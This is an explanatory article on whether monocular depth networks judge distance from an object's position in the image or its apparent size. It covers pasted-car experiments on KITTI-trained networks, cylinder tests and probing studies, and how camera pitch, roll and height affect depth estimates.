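# Which visual cues monocular depth networks rely on

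## Cues to depth in a single image and how to test for them

Monocular depth estimation means working out, from one ordinary photograph, how far each visible point is from the camera. It is usually done with a monocular depth network, a neural network that takes one image and outputs a distance, or a relative distance, for every pixel. Engineers want these networks for driving, robotics and augmented reality because one camera is cheaper and simpler than a laser scanner or a calibrated pair of cameras. The best networks are now accurate on a wide range of images. Which image features determine their output is a separate question, and it matters when someone mounts the camera differently or points it at an unfamiliar object.

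A photograph records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. A toy car 7.5 cm tall, seen from 1 m away, covers as many pixels as a real car 1.5 m tall at 20 m. In their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call the problem ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical images. They add that the lens creates another ambiguity, since two cameras with different fields of view can take nearly the same picture of a room from different distances.

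Networks differ in how much of this ambiguity they are trained to resolve. Some output metric depth, in metres, while others output relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown added constant. Many output disparity, which is proportional to one divided by depth, so near objects get large values and the horizon gets zero.

### Training, datasets and error measures

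Depth networks are trained in three main ways. In the most direct, the network learns to reproduce distances measured by a laser scanner or depth camera. A network can also learn from stereo pairs, which are two photographs taken side by side. It predicts a disparity for each pixel of one image, a program uses those disparities to reconstruct the other image, and the network learns to reduce the mismatch. With video, the program reconstructs one frame from another, and a second network estimates how the camera moved between them. Depth foundation models, which are large networks meant to work on any image, train on many datasets and combine several sources. The first version of Depth Anything used 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones.

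Studies in this literature often use two datasets, KITTI and NYU Depth v2. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes KITTI, a set of driving scenes they recorded in and around Karlsruhe from a Volkswagen station wagon. The cameras were fixed 1.65 m above the road, roughly level, with about 54 cm between the two in each stereo pair, and a laser scanner was mounted on the roof. NYU Depth v2 covers 464 indoor scenes, mostly homes and offices, with distances measured by a Kinect depth camera.

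The most common score is the absolute relative error, which is the absolute difference between predicted and true depth, divided by the true depth and averaged over all pixels. A value of 0.10, or 10%, corresponds to an error of 2 m at a distance of 20 m. Papers often also report the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For networks that output relative depth, evaluators first apply scale-and-shift alignment. They multiply the whole prediction by one number and add another, choosing both to fit the true depth as closely as possible, so a network that doubled every distance would still get a perfect score.

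### The pictorial cues

Geometry alone cannot determine distance from a single image, so a network has to use pictorial cues, which are features of the image that carry information about distance. Psychologists catalogued these cues long before depth networks existed. The list below follows *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* by van Dijk and de Croon, who drew it from research on human vision.

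- Vertical position: on flat ground, farther objects meet the ground closer to the horizon. On a beach, the nearest towel lies at the bottom of the photograph and the farthest just below the sea.
- Apparent size and familiar size: of two identical buses, the farther one looks smaller. Familiar size is the knowledge that turns this into a distance. A front door is about two metres tall, so one that covers only a few pixels must be far away.
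- Occlusion: a parked van that hides part of a shop window is nearer than the shop. Occlusion gives the order of two objects and says nothing about the gap between them.
- Texture gradient: cobblestones look coarse underfoot and fine at the end of the street.
- Linear perspective: the rails of a straight railway line appear to converge.
- Shading: light usually comes from above, so a dent in a car door is dark along its upper edge. This mostly reveals the shape of a surface. Cast shadows also help, by tying an object to a place on the ground.
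- Focus blur: in a portrait, the background is soft while the face is sharp. Blur by itself does not reveal whether an object lies in front of the plane of focus or behind it.
- Haze, or aerial perspective: distant hills look pale and bluish. The effect needs kilometres of air.

Van Dijk and de Croon expected only vertical position and apparent size to help much in judging the distance to obstacles in KITTI. The images are too coarse for texture and blur to be useful, and the distances are too short for haze. People use both vertical position and apparent size. In one experiment that van Dijk and de Croon cite, the apparent size of cubes shifted people's distance judgements even though nobody had told them the cubes' true size.

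Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often height in the picture and apparent size correctly indicate which of two objects is closer, using indoor photographs with measured depth. When the two objects differed clearly in height in the picture, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of pairs. When they differed clearly in apparent size, the larger one was closer in 58.1%. The second figure is low because indoor objects vary widely in actual size, so a distant sofa can look bigger than a nearby mug. Apparent size is a much better guide for cars on a road.

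### Two formulas for distance

Both cues yield an exact distance if certain things are known. Picture the scene from the side. The camera is a single point at height Y above a flat road, and an upright image plane stands a distance f in front of it, where f is the focal length expressed in pixels. An object of height H stands on the road at distance Z. Draw one line from the camera to the top of the object and another to its foot. The two lines cross the image plane h pixels apart. The large triangle, from the camera to the object, has the same shape as the small one, from the camera to the image plane, so h/f = H/Z, and therefore

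Z = fH/h.

Now draw a level line from the camera towards the horizon. It crosses the image plane at the row y_h, the horizon level. The line to the foot of the object crosses lower down, at the row y of the ground contact point (rows count downwards). Over the distance Z this line falls by the camera's height Y, and over the distance f it falls by y − y_h. The triangles again have the same shape, which gives

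Z = fY/(y − y_h).

The size formula requires the object's true height, so a network that uses it must identify the type of object and have learned how large such objects are. The position formula works for any type of object, but it requires flat ground and a known camera pose (height and tilt). Both formulas also require the camera's focal length.

The position formula is an approximation for small tilts. *GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact version for a camera pitched upwards by an angle θ, Z = fY/(v cos θ − f sin θ), where v is the number of rows between the contact point and the centre of the image. For a small θ, measured in radians, the denominator is close to v − fθ, so pitching the camera moves the horizon up or down the image by about fθ pixels.

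With values close to KITTI's (a focal length of 721 pixels, a camera 1.65 m above the road and a car 1.5 m tall), a car 20 m away meets the road about 59 pixels below the horizon and is 54 pixels tall. (*Monocular 3D Object Detection with Decoupled Structured Polygon Estimation* (2020) uses an average height of 1.46 m for KITTI vehicles.) At 40 m both measurements halve, to about 30 and 27 pixels. The ratio of the car's height in pixels to its distance below the horizon is H/Y, here 1.5/1.65, at every distance. As long as the camera stays at one height and the cars are all about equally tall, either measurement can be computed from the other.

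The size and position formulas give different depths when an assumption behind one of them fails. A van 2 m tall at 20 m covers 72 pixels. If it is mistaken for a car, the size formula puts it at 15 m, while the position formula still gives 20 m. Tilting the camera down by one degree raises both the horizon and the contact point by about 13 pixels. If the position formula still uses the old horizon, it gives 25 m for a car at 20 m and roughly 69 m for a car at 40 m. In *CHARM3R*, a study of car detectors at unfamiliar camera heights, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) show that raising the camera by ΔH leaves an object's depth unchanged but shifts it down the image by fΔH/Z pixels. Raising the camera by half a metre moves the car at 20 m down by 18 pixels, so a position formula that assumes a camera height of 1.65 m places it at about 15 m.

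### Why a test score does not reveal the cue

On KITTI's own test images these assumptions nearly always hold, so a network that relies on position and a network that relies on size should score about the same. Koledić and colleagues tested this directly by training two versions of one network on KITTI, each with a different output that a formula then converts to metres. One version predicts depth as it would be at a standard focal length, which suits the size cue. The other predicts, for every pixel, the image row of the point on the ground directly beneath it, and the position formula converts that row to depth. Each format favours one cue but doesn't force the network to use it. Tested on KITTI, the size version had an absolute relative error of 5.78% and the position version 5.70%.

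On other driving datasets, with other cameras, the two versions' errors diverged in ways their KITTI scores did not predict. The size version had the higher error on Waymo (19.12% against 13.42% for the position version) but the lower error on Argoverse (10.51% against 14.72%).

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Vertical position doesn't fit this definition neatly, because inferring depth from it is geometrically sound whenever the rule's assumptions hold.

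### Four kinds of evidence

Finding out which cue a network uses takes a different sort of test, and researchers have tried four.

An intervention experiment changes one thing in the input and measures how the output responds. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cut-out cars into KITTI images at a range of simulated distances. In one set only the car's position varied with distance, in another only its size, and in a control set both did. The control was needed because a network might fail on any pasted car. If the output follows the altered cue, that cue influences the network, at least in images of this kind. The four networks they tested followed position, not size. A variant is the cue conflict, an image in which two cues point to different distances, which tests which one the network follows. All such tests are limited by their use of edited images. A car of the wrong size for its place on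 the road never occurs in the training data, and a network's response to it may not carry over to other scenes, such as one where the point where the car meets the road is hidden.

A cue can also be tested by making it the only one present. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, place five objects of the same kind on a level surface and make one differ from the rest in both size and distance. From a chosen viewpoint, the two differences cancel and all five look alike. The researchers then add a single cue. Raising the camera introduces vertical position, and sliding the odd object along the line of sight introduces a difference in apparent size. In rendered views without cues, the small version of Depth Anything V2 was right about whether the odd object was nearer or farther 51.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.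 It reached 99.4% in rendered views with vertical position alone, 90.8% with apparent size alone and 59.0% with familiar size alone. A high score shows that the network can order objects by depth from that cue alone, but not how much weight it gives the cue when others are present. A network could well order objects by size when size is the only cue and still follow position when the two disagree.

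Masking experiments hide parts of an image to find the pixels without which the depth map deteriorates. This locates the regions that matter, but van Dijk and de Croon object that a collection of sensitive features is not yet an explanation in terms of depth cues. For example, the bottom edge of a car marks its ground contact point and is also one of the two edges between which its apparent size is measured, so a network that needs those pixels might be using either cue.

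Probing examines the network's internal features without altering the image. A probe is a small model, such as a classifier, trained on those features while the network stays frozen. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) probed 20 large vision models on six tasks, each representing one depth cue. For example, finding the horizon line represented vertical position, and deciding which of two objects is larger in reality represented size. Depth Anything V2 ranked first on average. Danier and colleagues conclude only that models may use such cues to infer depth. Their caution is justified because a successful probe shows that the features contain the information, not that the output depends on it. Zou and Marttinen found a gap between the two in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. On rendered scenes where vertical position suggested the wrong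 object was closer, a probe on the features of Qwen3-VL-8B identified the closer object in 99.0% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in 42.8%.

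## Cars pasted at the wrong size or height: position against apparent size

The pasted-car experiment is still the most direct test of whether networks built to estimate depth rely on an object's position or its apparent size. In a preprint of May 2019, van Dijk and de Croon tested only MonoDepth and wrote that they did not yet know whether other networks behaved the same way. They added SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner in the conference paper that followed.

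### Four networks trained on KITTI

The four networks learned from the same driving scenes but from different training signals.

- MonoDepth: Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, trained it on about 29,000 stereo pairs and no measured depth. The network receives the left image and outputs a disparity map for each of the two views. Besides errors in the reconstructed images, training penalises disagreement between the two maps.
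- SfMLearner: Zhou, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video*, did without stereo. They trained it on clips of three video frames. Nothing in such a clip fixes a length in metres, so the depths are correct only up to an unknown scale.
- LKVOLearner: Wang, Buenaposada and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Depth from Monocular Videos using Direct Methods*, also trained on single-camera video. In their best version a network makes a first guess at the camera's motion, and a fixed calculation then refines it by searching for the motion under which the frames match best.
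- Semodepth: Kuznietsov, Stückler and Leibe (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for Monocular Depth Map Prediction*, combined laser measurements with stereo pairs. The laser supplies true distances for a small share of the pixels, and the stereo pairs supply a training signal for the rest.

On the 697 KITTI images commonly used for testing, the KITTI-trained versions had absolute relative errors of 0.113 (Semodepth), 0.148 (MonoDepth), 0.151 (LKVOLearner) and 0.208 (SfMLearner).

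KITTI's cameras were fixed to the car, so a given image row nearly always showed road at about the same distance. Training did little to weaken this link between row and distance, at least for two of the networks. Godard and colleagues mirrored images left to right and shifted their brightness and colour, while Kuznietsov and colleagues varied only the brightness. Neither procedure changes a car's vertical position or size in the image.

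What the networks learned was also specific to KITTI's camera. A MonoDepth trained only on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, had an absolute relative error of 0.699 on 200 KITTI images, compared with 0.124 for the version trained on KITTI. Godard and colleagues thought the difference in camera calibration probably explained the gap. Either cue could have produced this failure, because the size formula and the position formula both contain the focal length.

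### Placing the cars

Van Dijk and de Croon took their cut-outs, mostly cars, from KITTI's scene flow dataset. They labelled each one with its position relative to the camera, such as one lane to the left and facing the camera, and marked where the test images had room for another vehicle. They could then paste an oncoming car from the left lane into an empty left lane, which kept the edited images plausible.

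They had no true distances for the pasted cars, so they worked with ratios. A car at its original size and position has a relative distance of 1.0. To simulate a new distance Z′ in place of the original distance Z, they multiplied the size of the cut-out by

s = Z/Z′

and moved its ground contact point from (x, y) to

x′ = x · Z/Z′, y′ = y_h + (y − y_h) · Z/Z′.

Both rules follow from the distance formulas. The coordinates x and y are measured in pixels from the centre of the image, and y_h is the horizon level, which Van Dijk and de Croon assumed to be the same in every picture. They raised Z′/Z from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.1.

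In the control set, they applied both rules, moving the car towards the horizon and shrinking it. In the position-only set, they moved the car but kept its original size in pixels. In the size-only set, they shrank it but left the point where it touches the ground at the same height in the image.

Each car's distance was the average of the depth map over a flat patch on its front or rear, around the headlights or tail lights. Averaging over the whole car would have mixed in its length, and the length a network assigns to a car very likely depends on how large the car looks. Comparing ratios of distances also made it possible to include SfMLearner and LKVOLearner, whose depth maps have an unknown scale. The scale cancels when one distance is divided by another, provided that it stays the same from image to image.

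### Results

The table applies the equations to the example car used earlier, which is 1.5 m tall and 20 m from a camera mounted 1.65 m above the road. The last column gives the networks' response over the whole range of relative distances.

| Image set | Height of car | Contact point below horizon | Distance by position formula | Distance by size formula | Networks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
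| Original, relative distance 1.0 | 54 px | 59 px | 20 m | 20 m | reference |
| Size and position, 3.0 | 18 px | 20 px | 60 m | 60 m | close to the simulated distance, except for LKVOLearner |
| Position only, 3.0 | 54 px | 20 px | 60 m | 20 m | roughly follow the position formula |
| Size only, 3.0 | 18 px | 59 px | 20 m | 60 m | no change |

In the control set, MonoDepth, SfMLearner and Semodepth estimated distances close to the simulated ones, so pasting a car into a picture did not by itself distort their estimates. LKVOLearner overestimated the distances, which makes its other two curves harder to interpret.

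With position alone, all four networks still gave roughly the right distance. MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner put the car somewhat too far away, and Semodepth put it somewhat too near. The estimates varied more than in the control set, although van Dijk and de Croon give the spread and the sample size (N = 1862) only for MonoDepth.

Changing only a car's size did not change its estimated distance in any of the four networks, even when the car was shrunk to a third of its original size.

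Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the networks rely primarily on vertical position, but they also observed some change in the networks' behaviour when size no longer varied with distance. A small influence of size could explain this change only if the errors went in the right direction. If a network took a weighted average of the logarithms of the distances given by the two formulas, with nine tenths of the weight on position and one tenth on size, then at a relative distance of 3.0 it would put the position-only car at 2.7 times its original distance, which is too near, and the size-only car at 1.1 times. Only Semodepth put the position-only car too near, and even its estimates stayed flat in the size-only set. The other three networks put the position-only car too far away. Their errors look more like a reaction to an unusual image than a small contribution from the size formula.

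Because the four networks behaved alike, van Dijk and de Croon also suggest that the result does not depend strongly on a network's architecture or on how it was trained. The evidence is better for training than for architecture, because three of the four have related designs. Wang and colleagues took their network's layout from MonoDepth, which Godard and colleagues had loosely modelled on DispNet, an earlier network for stereo images. Zhou and colleagues adopted DispNet for SfMLearner. Semodepth has a different encoder, the standard image-recognition network ResNet-50. All four are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image, and all learned from the same camera car, so we can't infer from their agreement how networks trained on footage from many cameras behave.

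### A small car is also a correct answer

The size-only pictures have a weakness, because a network that ignores the car's smaller size can still be right. At a relative distance of 3.0, the example car is 18 pixels tall and touches the road 59 pixels below the horizon, exactly as a half-metre-tall car 20 m away would. The wheels of an ordinary car 60 m away would appear that low only if they were 3.3 m beneath the road surface, where the road would hide them. If the road is flat, a camera could photograph only the half-metre car, and a network that answers "20 m" is right about it.

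People also see a shrunken car low in the image as close. In *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a TU Delft page about the research, van Dijk says that he and de Croon noticed this only very late. To them, the car looked like "a remote-controlled car toy driving close to us on the highway".

The position-only pictures can also be read in two ways. At 3.0, the picture could show a car 4.5 m tall and 60 m away, or an ordinary car 20 m away hovering 1.1 m above the road. Either scene could in principle be photographed. The networks' depth estimates fit the 4.5 m car on the ground.

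The experiment tests whether the networks follow ground geometry or familiar size when the two conflict. It can't show that the networks wrongly ignore size, because the edited pictures have no true distance apart from the one the experimenters had in mind. For slightly altered cars, following the ground is sensible. At a relative distance of 1.1, the size-only car is 1.36 m tall, about as low as a sports car, and any driver would use the road to judge its distance.

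The results still support a narrower conclusion, that when a car stands on a visible stretch of road, these networks estimate its distance from where it meets the road, and the usual height of cars has no measurable effect. This is still surprising for the larger changes in size, because real cars in Karlsruhe are not half a metre tall, and a network that combined position with apparent size might have given an estimate between 20 m and 60 m. People's judgements of the cubes did respond to apparent size, even though height in the picture was also available.

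This reliance can cause errors when a hill or a tilted camera makes the assumed ground geometry wrong, even if the car's apparent size is right. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilted camera by cropping KITTI images higher or lower. The cropping left each car's size in pixels unchanged, but the estimated distances to obstacles still shifted.

Pasting cars into images also doesn't show how a network gets from the contact point to a distance. The network might use the image row directly, or it might estimate the depth of the road surface and give the car the same depth as the tarmac under its wheels. On a flat road with a fixed camera, both methods give the same answer, and moving a car up the picture changes both the row and the tarmac next to it.

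Van Dijk and de Croon suggest two likely reasons why the networks rely on vertical position rather than apparent size. One is the lack of variation in the training images. In KITTI, the position rule works for every object on the road with a single constant, the focal length times the camera height, whereas the size rule needs separate constants for cars, vans and pedestrians. A network that can do equally well with either rule therefore has less to learn if it uses position. The other possible reason is convolution. A filter that responds to a car in one part of the image responds to the same car elsewhere, but not necessarily to one twice as large, so the network needs additional learning to recognise cars at every size. This could explain why size is hard to use, but not how the networks obtain vertical position, since a network that responded identically everywhere in the image would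 have no access to it.

### Black cylinders with nothing but size

Other networks do make some use of size when the picture contains little else. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) generated 23,800 images of black cylinders at various distances against a white background, with no road, texture or shading. They modelled the images on experiments in which people judged the distance of plain objects, and they intended the only cue to be relative size, the difference in apparent size between the objects.

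They tested the published versions of three networks. DenseDepth has one version trained on the indoor photographs of NYU Depth v2 and another trained on KITTI. Monodepth2, the successor of MonoDepth, was also trained on KITTI. MiDaS was trained on a mixture of datasets so that it would work on unfamiliar kinds of images. They scored each network by the share of pixels on the cylinders whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The nearer cylinder covers many more pixels, so a large error on the farther one would barely have lowered this score. They therefore also computed the score after rescaling the two cylinders to equal size, which lowered it on average.

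Mean accuracy across all networks was about 77%, and the first three versions of MiDaS reached about 85% with rescaling. Training data made a large difference. DenseDepth did well when trained on NYU Depth v2 but was among the worst when trained on KITTI. The network design was the same in both cases, so the comparison supports van Dijk and de Croon's suspicion about the training images. Indoors, people hold cameras at many heights and angles, so an object's vertical position in the picture is a less reliable guide to its distance than it is on a road.

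The 77% is less impressive than it looks, however, because Arampatzakis and colleagues applied scale-and-shift alignment before scoring. In a street scene, thousands of points at different depths constrain the scale and the shift. But a picture of two cylinders contains little more than two depths, and a scale and a shift can fit any two distinct values exactly.

If the cylinders stand 5 m and 10 m away, their true disparities are 0.20 and 0.10. A network that outputs 0.51 and 0.50 barely distinguishes them, but multiplying its outputs by 10 and subtracting 4.9 gives 0.20 and 0.10, a perfect score. Multiplying by −10 and adding 5.2 gives a perfect score even to a network that gets the order wrong, with 0.50 for the near cylinder and 0.51 for the far one, unless the evaluator rules out negative multipliers. The networks lose points mainly when they give both cylinders the same depth or an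 uneven depth across one cylinder.

A tolerance of 1.25 is also loose when the cylinders stand close together. If they are 5 m and 7 m away, a network that puts both at 6 m is within tolerance for both. To interpret the 77%, one would need to know what a network that always outputs the same depth would score on the same images. Arampatzakis and colleagues describe their study as preliminary and conclude only that MiDaS may have partially learned the cue.

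Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's test avoids the difficulty because the network only has to predict whether an object is nearer or farther than its neighbours. Depth Anything V2's high score from apparent size alone is therefore firmer evidence that a depth network can use size.

These results are compatible with those from the pasted cars. A network may rely almost entirely on the contact point when an object stands on a visible road, and use size instead when the picture shows no ground. People's use of a cue can also depend on the scene. In a 1966 experiment by William Epstein, which van Dijk and de Croon cite in their preprint, objects lower in the visual field looked farther away when the background resembled a ceiling, the reverse of what happens above a floor. The two sets of findings also concern different networks. None of the four that van Dijk and de Croon tested was used in the cylinder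 experiment or in Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos's experiment. MonoDepth could still fail on cylinders, and MiDaS could still estimate a greater distance for a shrunken car.

### Depth foundation models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the pasted-car test on depth foundation models such as Depth Anything V2, MoGe or UniDepthV2. The evidence for the strongest form of the claim, that a car's apparent size has no effect on its estimated distance, therefore comes from tests of four convolutional networks presented at conferences in 2017 and 2018.

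The claim may not hold unchanged for depth foundation models, which learn from many datasets recorded with different cameras. Across these datasets, a given image row doesn't correspond to one distance, so a rule based on the row alone would often fail in training. The models' features also contain information about size, though the depth output may not depend on it. The size probe of Danier and colleagues scored between 82% and 84% on the features of Depth Anything V2, depending on the version.

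In the closest recent experiment, Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, digitally zoomed into 800 photographs by cropping out the middle and enlarging it to the original size, by factors of up to 3. Cropping a photograph doesn't move anything in the scene, so the estimated depth of every point still in view should stay the same. They describe a network's response by an exponent α, where the estimated depth changes in proportion to s^(−α) for a zoom factor of s. The correct value is 0, and a value of 1 means that a twofold zoom halves the estimated depth.

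The small metric version of Depth Anything V2 had an α of 0.95, so its output changed almost as if the camera had moved closer. In one KITTI image, the median estimated distance to the same points fell from 28.5 m to 7.8 m at threefold zoom. Noor and Arifin then tested the two effects of zooming, cropping and enlargement, separately. Removing the surroundings of the crop without enlarging it multiplied the estimated depth by 0.96, while enlarging the crop by a factor of two multiplied it by 0.58.

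The zoom can't show that the network judges distance mainly from apparent size, as they conclude, because it changes size and position together. Enlarging the middle of a KITTI photograph twofold doubles both a car's height in pixels and the gap between its wheels and the horizon, since the horizon runs close to the centre of the image. With the original focal length, the size and position formulas both give half the distance. A network that used only the points where objects touch the ground would therefore also have an α near 1.

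Noor and Arifin also compared familiar objects, such as people, cars and chairs, with surfaces such as walls, floors and roads. They reasoned that if a network took its sense of scale from the known size of objects, its depth estimates for those objects should change less under zoom. But in 429 images that contained both, the estimates for objects did not change less. The median α for Depth Anything V2 was 1.07 on objects and 1.01 on surfaces. This is weak evidence against familiar size, because someone who knows that a car is 1.5 m tall, but not that the photograph has been enlarged, will also judge the car to be half as far away when it appears twice as large. The size formula predicts an α of 1 for such an observer, which is close to what Noor and Arifin measured.

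Zou and Marttinen made position and size contradict the true depth order in separate tests. Misleading position lowered accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models, but these were all vision-language models. The equivalent test is missing for networks that output a depth map. It would involve shrinking a car without moving its wheels, then moving the wheels without shrinking the car. The test would need the versions that output metres, because many relative-depth outputs contain an unknown constant that, unlike the unknown scale, does not cancel when one estimated distance is divided by another.

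## Tilted cameras: how far networks track pitch, roll and height

The position formula uses the camera's height and the horizon level to convert the image row where a car's wheels meet the road into a distance. The four driving networks judge distance by a car's position in the image rather than its size, so they must also obtain these two values somehow.

The network may have learned a single camera pose during training, so that each image row always corresponds to the same stretch of road. Or it may estimate the pose from each image, for example from the horizon or the point where lane markings converge. A fixed pose would work well on KITTI, where the camera's pose changed only with the car's suspension and the slope of the road, but it would fail on a vehicle with a different camera mount.

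Tilting the camera shows whether a network uses a built-in camera pose or estimates the pose from the image. The road in the depth map stays where it was before the tilt if the pose is built in, and moves with the road in the picture if the network estimates it.

### Recovering the horizon from a depth map

A depth map has no horizon marked on it, but one can calculate it from the road. Turning the position formula upside down gives

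1/Z = (y − y_h)/(fY),

so on a flat road disparity grows in proportion to the distance below the horizon. Plotted against the image row, the disparities of the road form a straight line that reaches zero at the horizon.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut out a central patch of road from each disparity map and fitted this line with RANSAC. This method fits lines to small random samples of points and keeps the one that fits the most points overall, so stray pixels have little effect. They repeated the fit five times per image and averaged the results. They determined the true horizon from KITTI's laser scanner measurements.

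In unmodified KITTI images, MonoDepth's estimated horizon followed the true horizon with a slope of 0.60 (r = 0.50, N = 1892). The slope would be 1 if the network tracked the horizon perfectly and 0 if it assumed a fixed camera pose. The result surprised van Dijk and de Croon, who had expected one or the other.

The slope of 0.60 is a rough estimate. A correlation of 0.50 means that the true horizon accounted for only a quarter of the variation in MonoDepth's horizon. The true horizon also moved by only about 10 pixels either way, and random errors in the laser-based values would lower the slope even if the network tracked the horizon well.

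Van Dijk and de Croon therefore ran a second test in which they set the shift themselves. They cut seven windows of 993 by 300 pixels from each image, at heights from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 pixels below it, which imitates a pitch of two to three degrees up or down. They then compared the horizon in each window's depth map with the horizon in the central window's. In their preprint, they report a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth (r = 0.92, N = 1358), below the 1 that full tracking would give. Errors in the laser data can't explain this shortfall. The other three networks also registered the shift but underestimated it.

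The shift in obstacles' estimated distances, mentioned earlier, appeared in these same cropped windows. Van Dijk and de Croon take this as a sign that the networks use an object's row in the image rather than how far it is below the horizon, because cropping changes only the row. A mixture of the two fits the results better. If the networks used only rows, the road in the depth map would not have moved, but MonoDepth's moved by about 70% of the true shift.

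Roll complicates the position formula because the horizon slopes across the image, so an object's distance depends on its horizontal as well as its vertical position. At a roll of 10 degrees, the horizon rises or falls by 35 pixels between the centre of the image and a point 200 pixels to the side. That is more than the gap between the horizon and the wheels of a car 40 m away.

To simulate camera roll, van Dijk and de Croon cut tilted windows from the KITTI images, at angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Points at equal depth on a flat road form a line parallel to the horizon, so they selected a thin slice of nearly equal disparities and measured its angle with a line detector. The road leaned in the right direction in all four networks' depth maps, but by less than the true angle.

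Cropping an image only approximates tilting the camera. A real tilt also makes vertical edges converge slightly, which a network could use to estimate pitch. The effect is small at two or three degrees, but networks might track pitch somewhat better if the camera were actually tilted.

### What a partly registered tilt does to distances

An illustrative calculation with KITTI's focal length of 721 pixels and camera height of 1.65 m shows how much the shortfall could matter. It assumes that a network applies the position formula with these values and that its horizon moves by 60% of the true shift.

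If the camera pitches by 0.8 degrees, moving the horizon by 10 pixels, the network's estimated horizon moves by only 6 pixels, which leaves an error of 4 pixels.

| True distance | Contact point below true horizon | Estimate if the camera pitches up | Estimate if the camera pitches down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 59 px | 19 m | 21 m |
| 40 m | 30 px | 35 m | 46 m |

For a small horizon error of e pixels, the error in distance is roughly eZ²/(fY), where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels and Y is the camera's height. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. The direction of the error also matters, because a car's nose dips when it brakes, which pitches the camera down and makes the car in front seem farther away than it is.

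### Raising and lowering the camera

Shifting a crop can't imitate a change in camera height, because raising the camera moves near objects down the picture more than distant ones. Kumar and colleagues tested height directly in simulated driving scenes, using 3D object detectors. These output a box around each car, including its distance, rather than a depth for every pixel. They trained the detectors at the height of an ordinary car's camera and tested them with cameras up to 0.70 m lower and 0.76 m higher.

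Changing the camera height should not affect a detector that relies on size alone, but one that relies on position and assumes a fixed camera height should place cars too near when the camera is raised and too far when it is lowered. Two detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT, showed the errors expected from relying on position. GUP Net's mean depth error was +0.53 m with the lowest camera, +0.03 m at the training height and −0.63 m with the highest. DEVIANT's mean errors were +0.46, +0.01 and −0.65 m.

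These errors are much smaller than a built-in camera height would produce on its own. If the training height were 1.65 m, raising the camera by 0.76 m would make the position formula place a car that is 20 m away at less than 14 m. The comparison is loose because the averages cover cars at many distances and leave out poorly matched boxes, but it suggests that the detectors partly corrected for the added height or used other cues.

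Even so, the errors made detection much less accurate. A standard score that counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70% fell from 53.8 to 9.5 with the lowest camera and to 7.2 with the highest. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the predicted depths with the true ones, the scores rose to 34.8 and 39.0 respectively, more than when they corrected any other single property of the box.

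Their remedy adds a second depth estimate. The detector predicts where the object touches the ground, and the position formula converts that point to a depth using the new camera height. On its own, this estimate erred in the opposite direction, by −0.80 m with the lowest camera and +0.55 m with the highest. Averaging the two kinds of estimate inside one network brought the mean error to within 0.1 m of zero and raised the scores to 19.5 and 27.3. Detectors trained at the new heights scored 71.0 and 62.3, so cancelling the mean error recovered only part of the lost performance.

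Kumar and colleagues also offer a proof that the ground-based estimate must err in this direction, but their approximation drops the term for the object's shift in the image, ΔH/Z, from the denominator while keeping the change in height in the numerator. With both terms included, the formula returns the true distance at any camera height, so the measured error must have another cause. Most likely, the detector's predicted contact points move less than the real ones when the camera moves.

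### Indoor networks and the poses they were trained on

A network's response to pose also depends on how much the pose varied in training. Zhao, Kong and Fowlkes (2020), in *Camera Pose Matters*, studied this indoors, where cameras point in many directions. They used InteriorNet, a collection of realistic computer-generated videos with varied pitch and height but almost no roll, and ScanNet, real videos of 1,513 indoor scenes in which all three vary. From each they drew three subsets with 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images apiece:

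- Natural: images chosen at random, so common poses dominate.
- Uniform: about equally many images from each range of pitch, then of roll and height as far as possible.
- Restricted: only images from cameras within 5 degrees of level and between 1.45 and 1.55 m above the floor. In ScanNet the roll was also within 5 degrees.

A plain network trained on the natural subset of InteriorNet had an absolute relative error of 0.154 on natural test images and 0.183 on uniform ones. On ScanNet, the two errors were 0.125 and 0.177. Pose may not explain all of these gaps, because images from steeply tilted cameras also differ in content, showing more floor and less wall, for example.

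Testing the networks on the same natural images gives a cleaner comparison. Networks trained on the restricted subset had an error of 0.265 on InteriorNet and 0.317 on ScanNet, against 0.154 and 0.125 for networks trained on the same number of images from the natural subset. Removing the variety of poses from the training set raised the error by 72% on InteriorNet and more than doubled it on ScanNet.

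*Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes* (2021) describes the same pattern for networks that learned without measured depth. A network trained on level images made larger errors as the camera's pitch increased, while networks trained on pitched images had a nearly constant error. Training on pitched images alone helped significantly more than training on rolled images alone, probably because pitch changes the relation between height in the picture and distance.

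### Turning the training images

The simplest remedy is to train more often on images with rare camera poses. Zhao and colleagues found that this increased the error on every test set, because the network trained repeatedly on the same few images and on fewer of the others.

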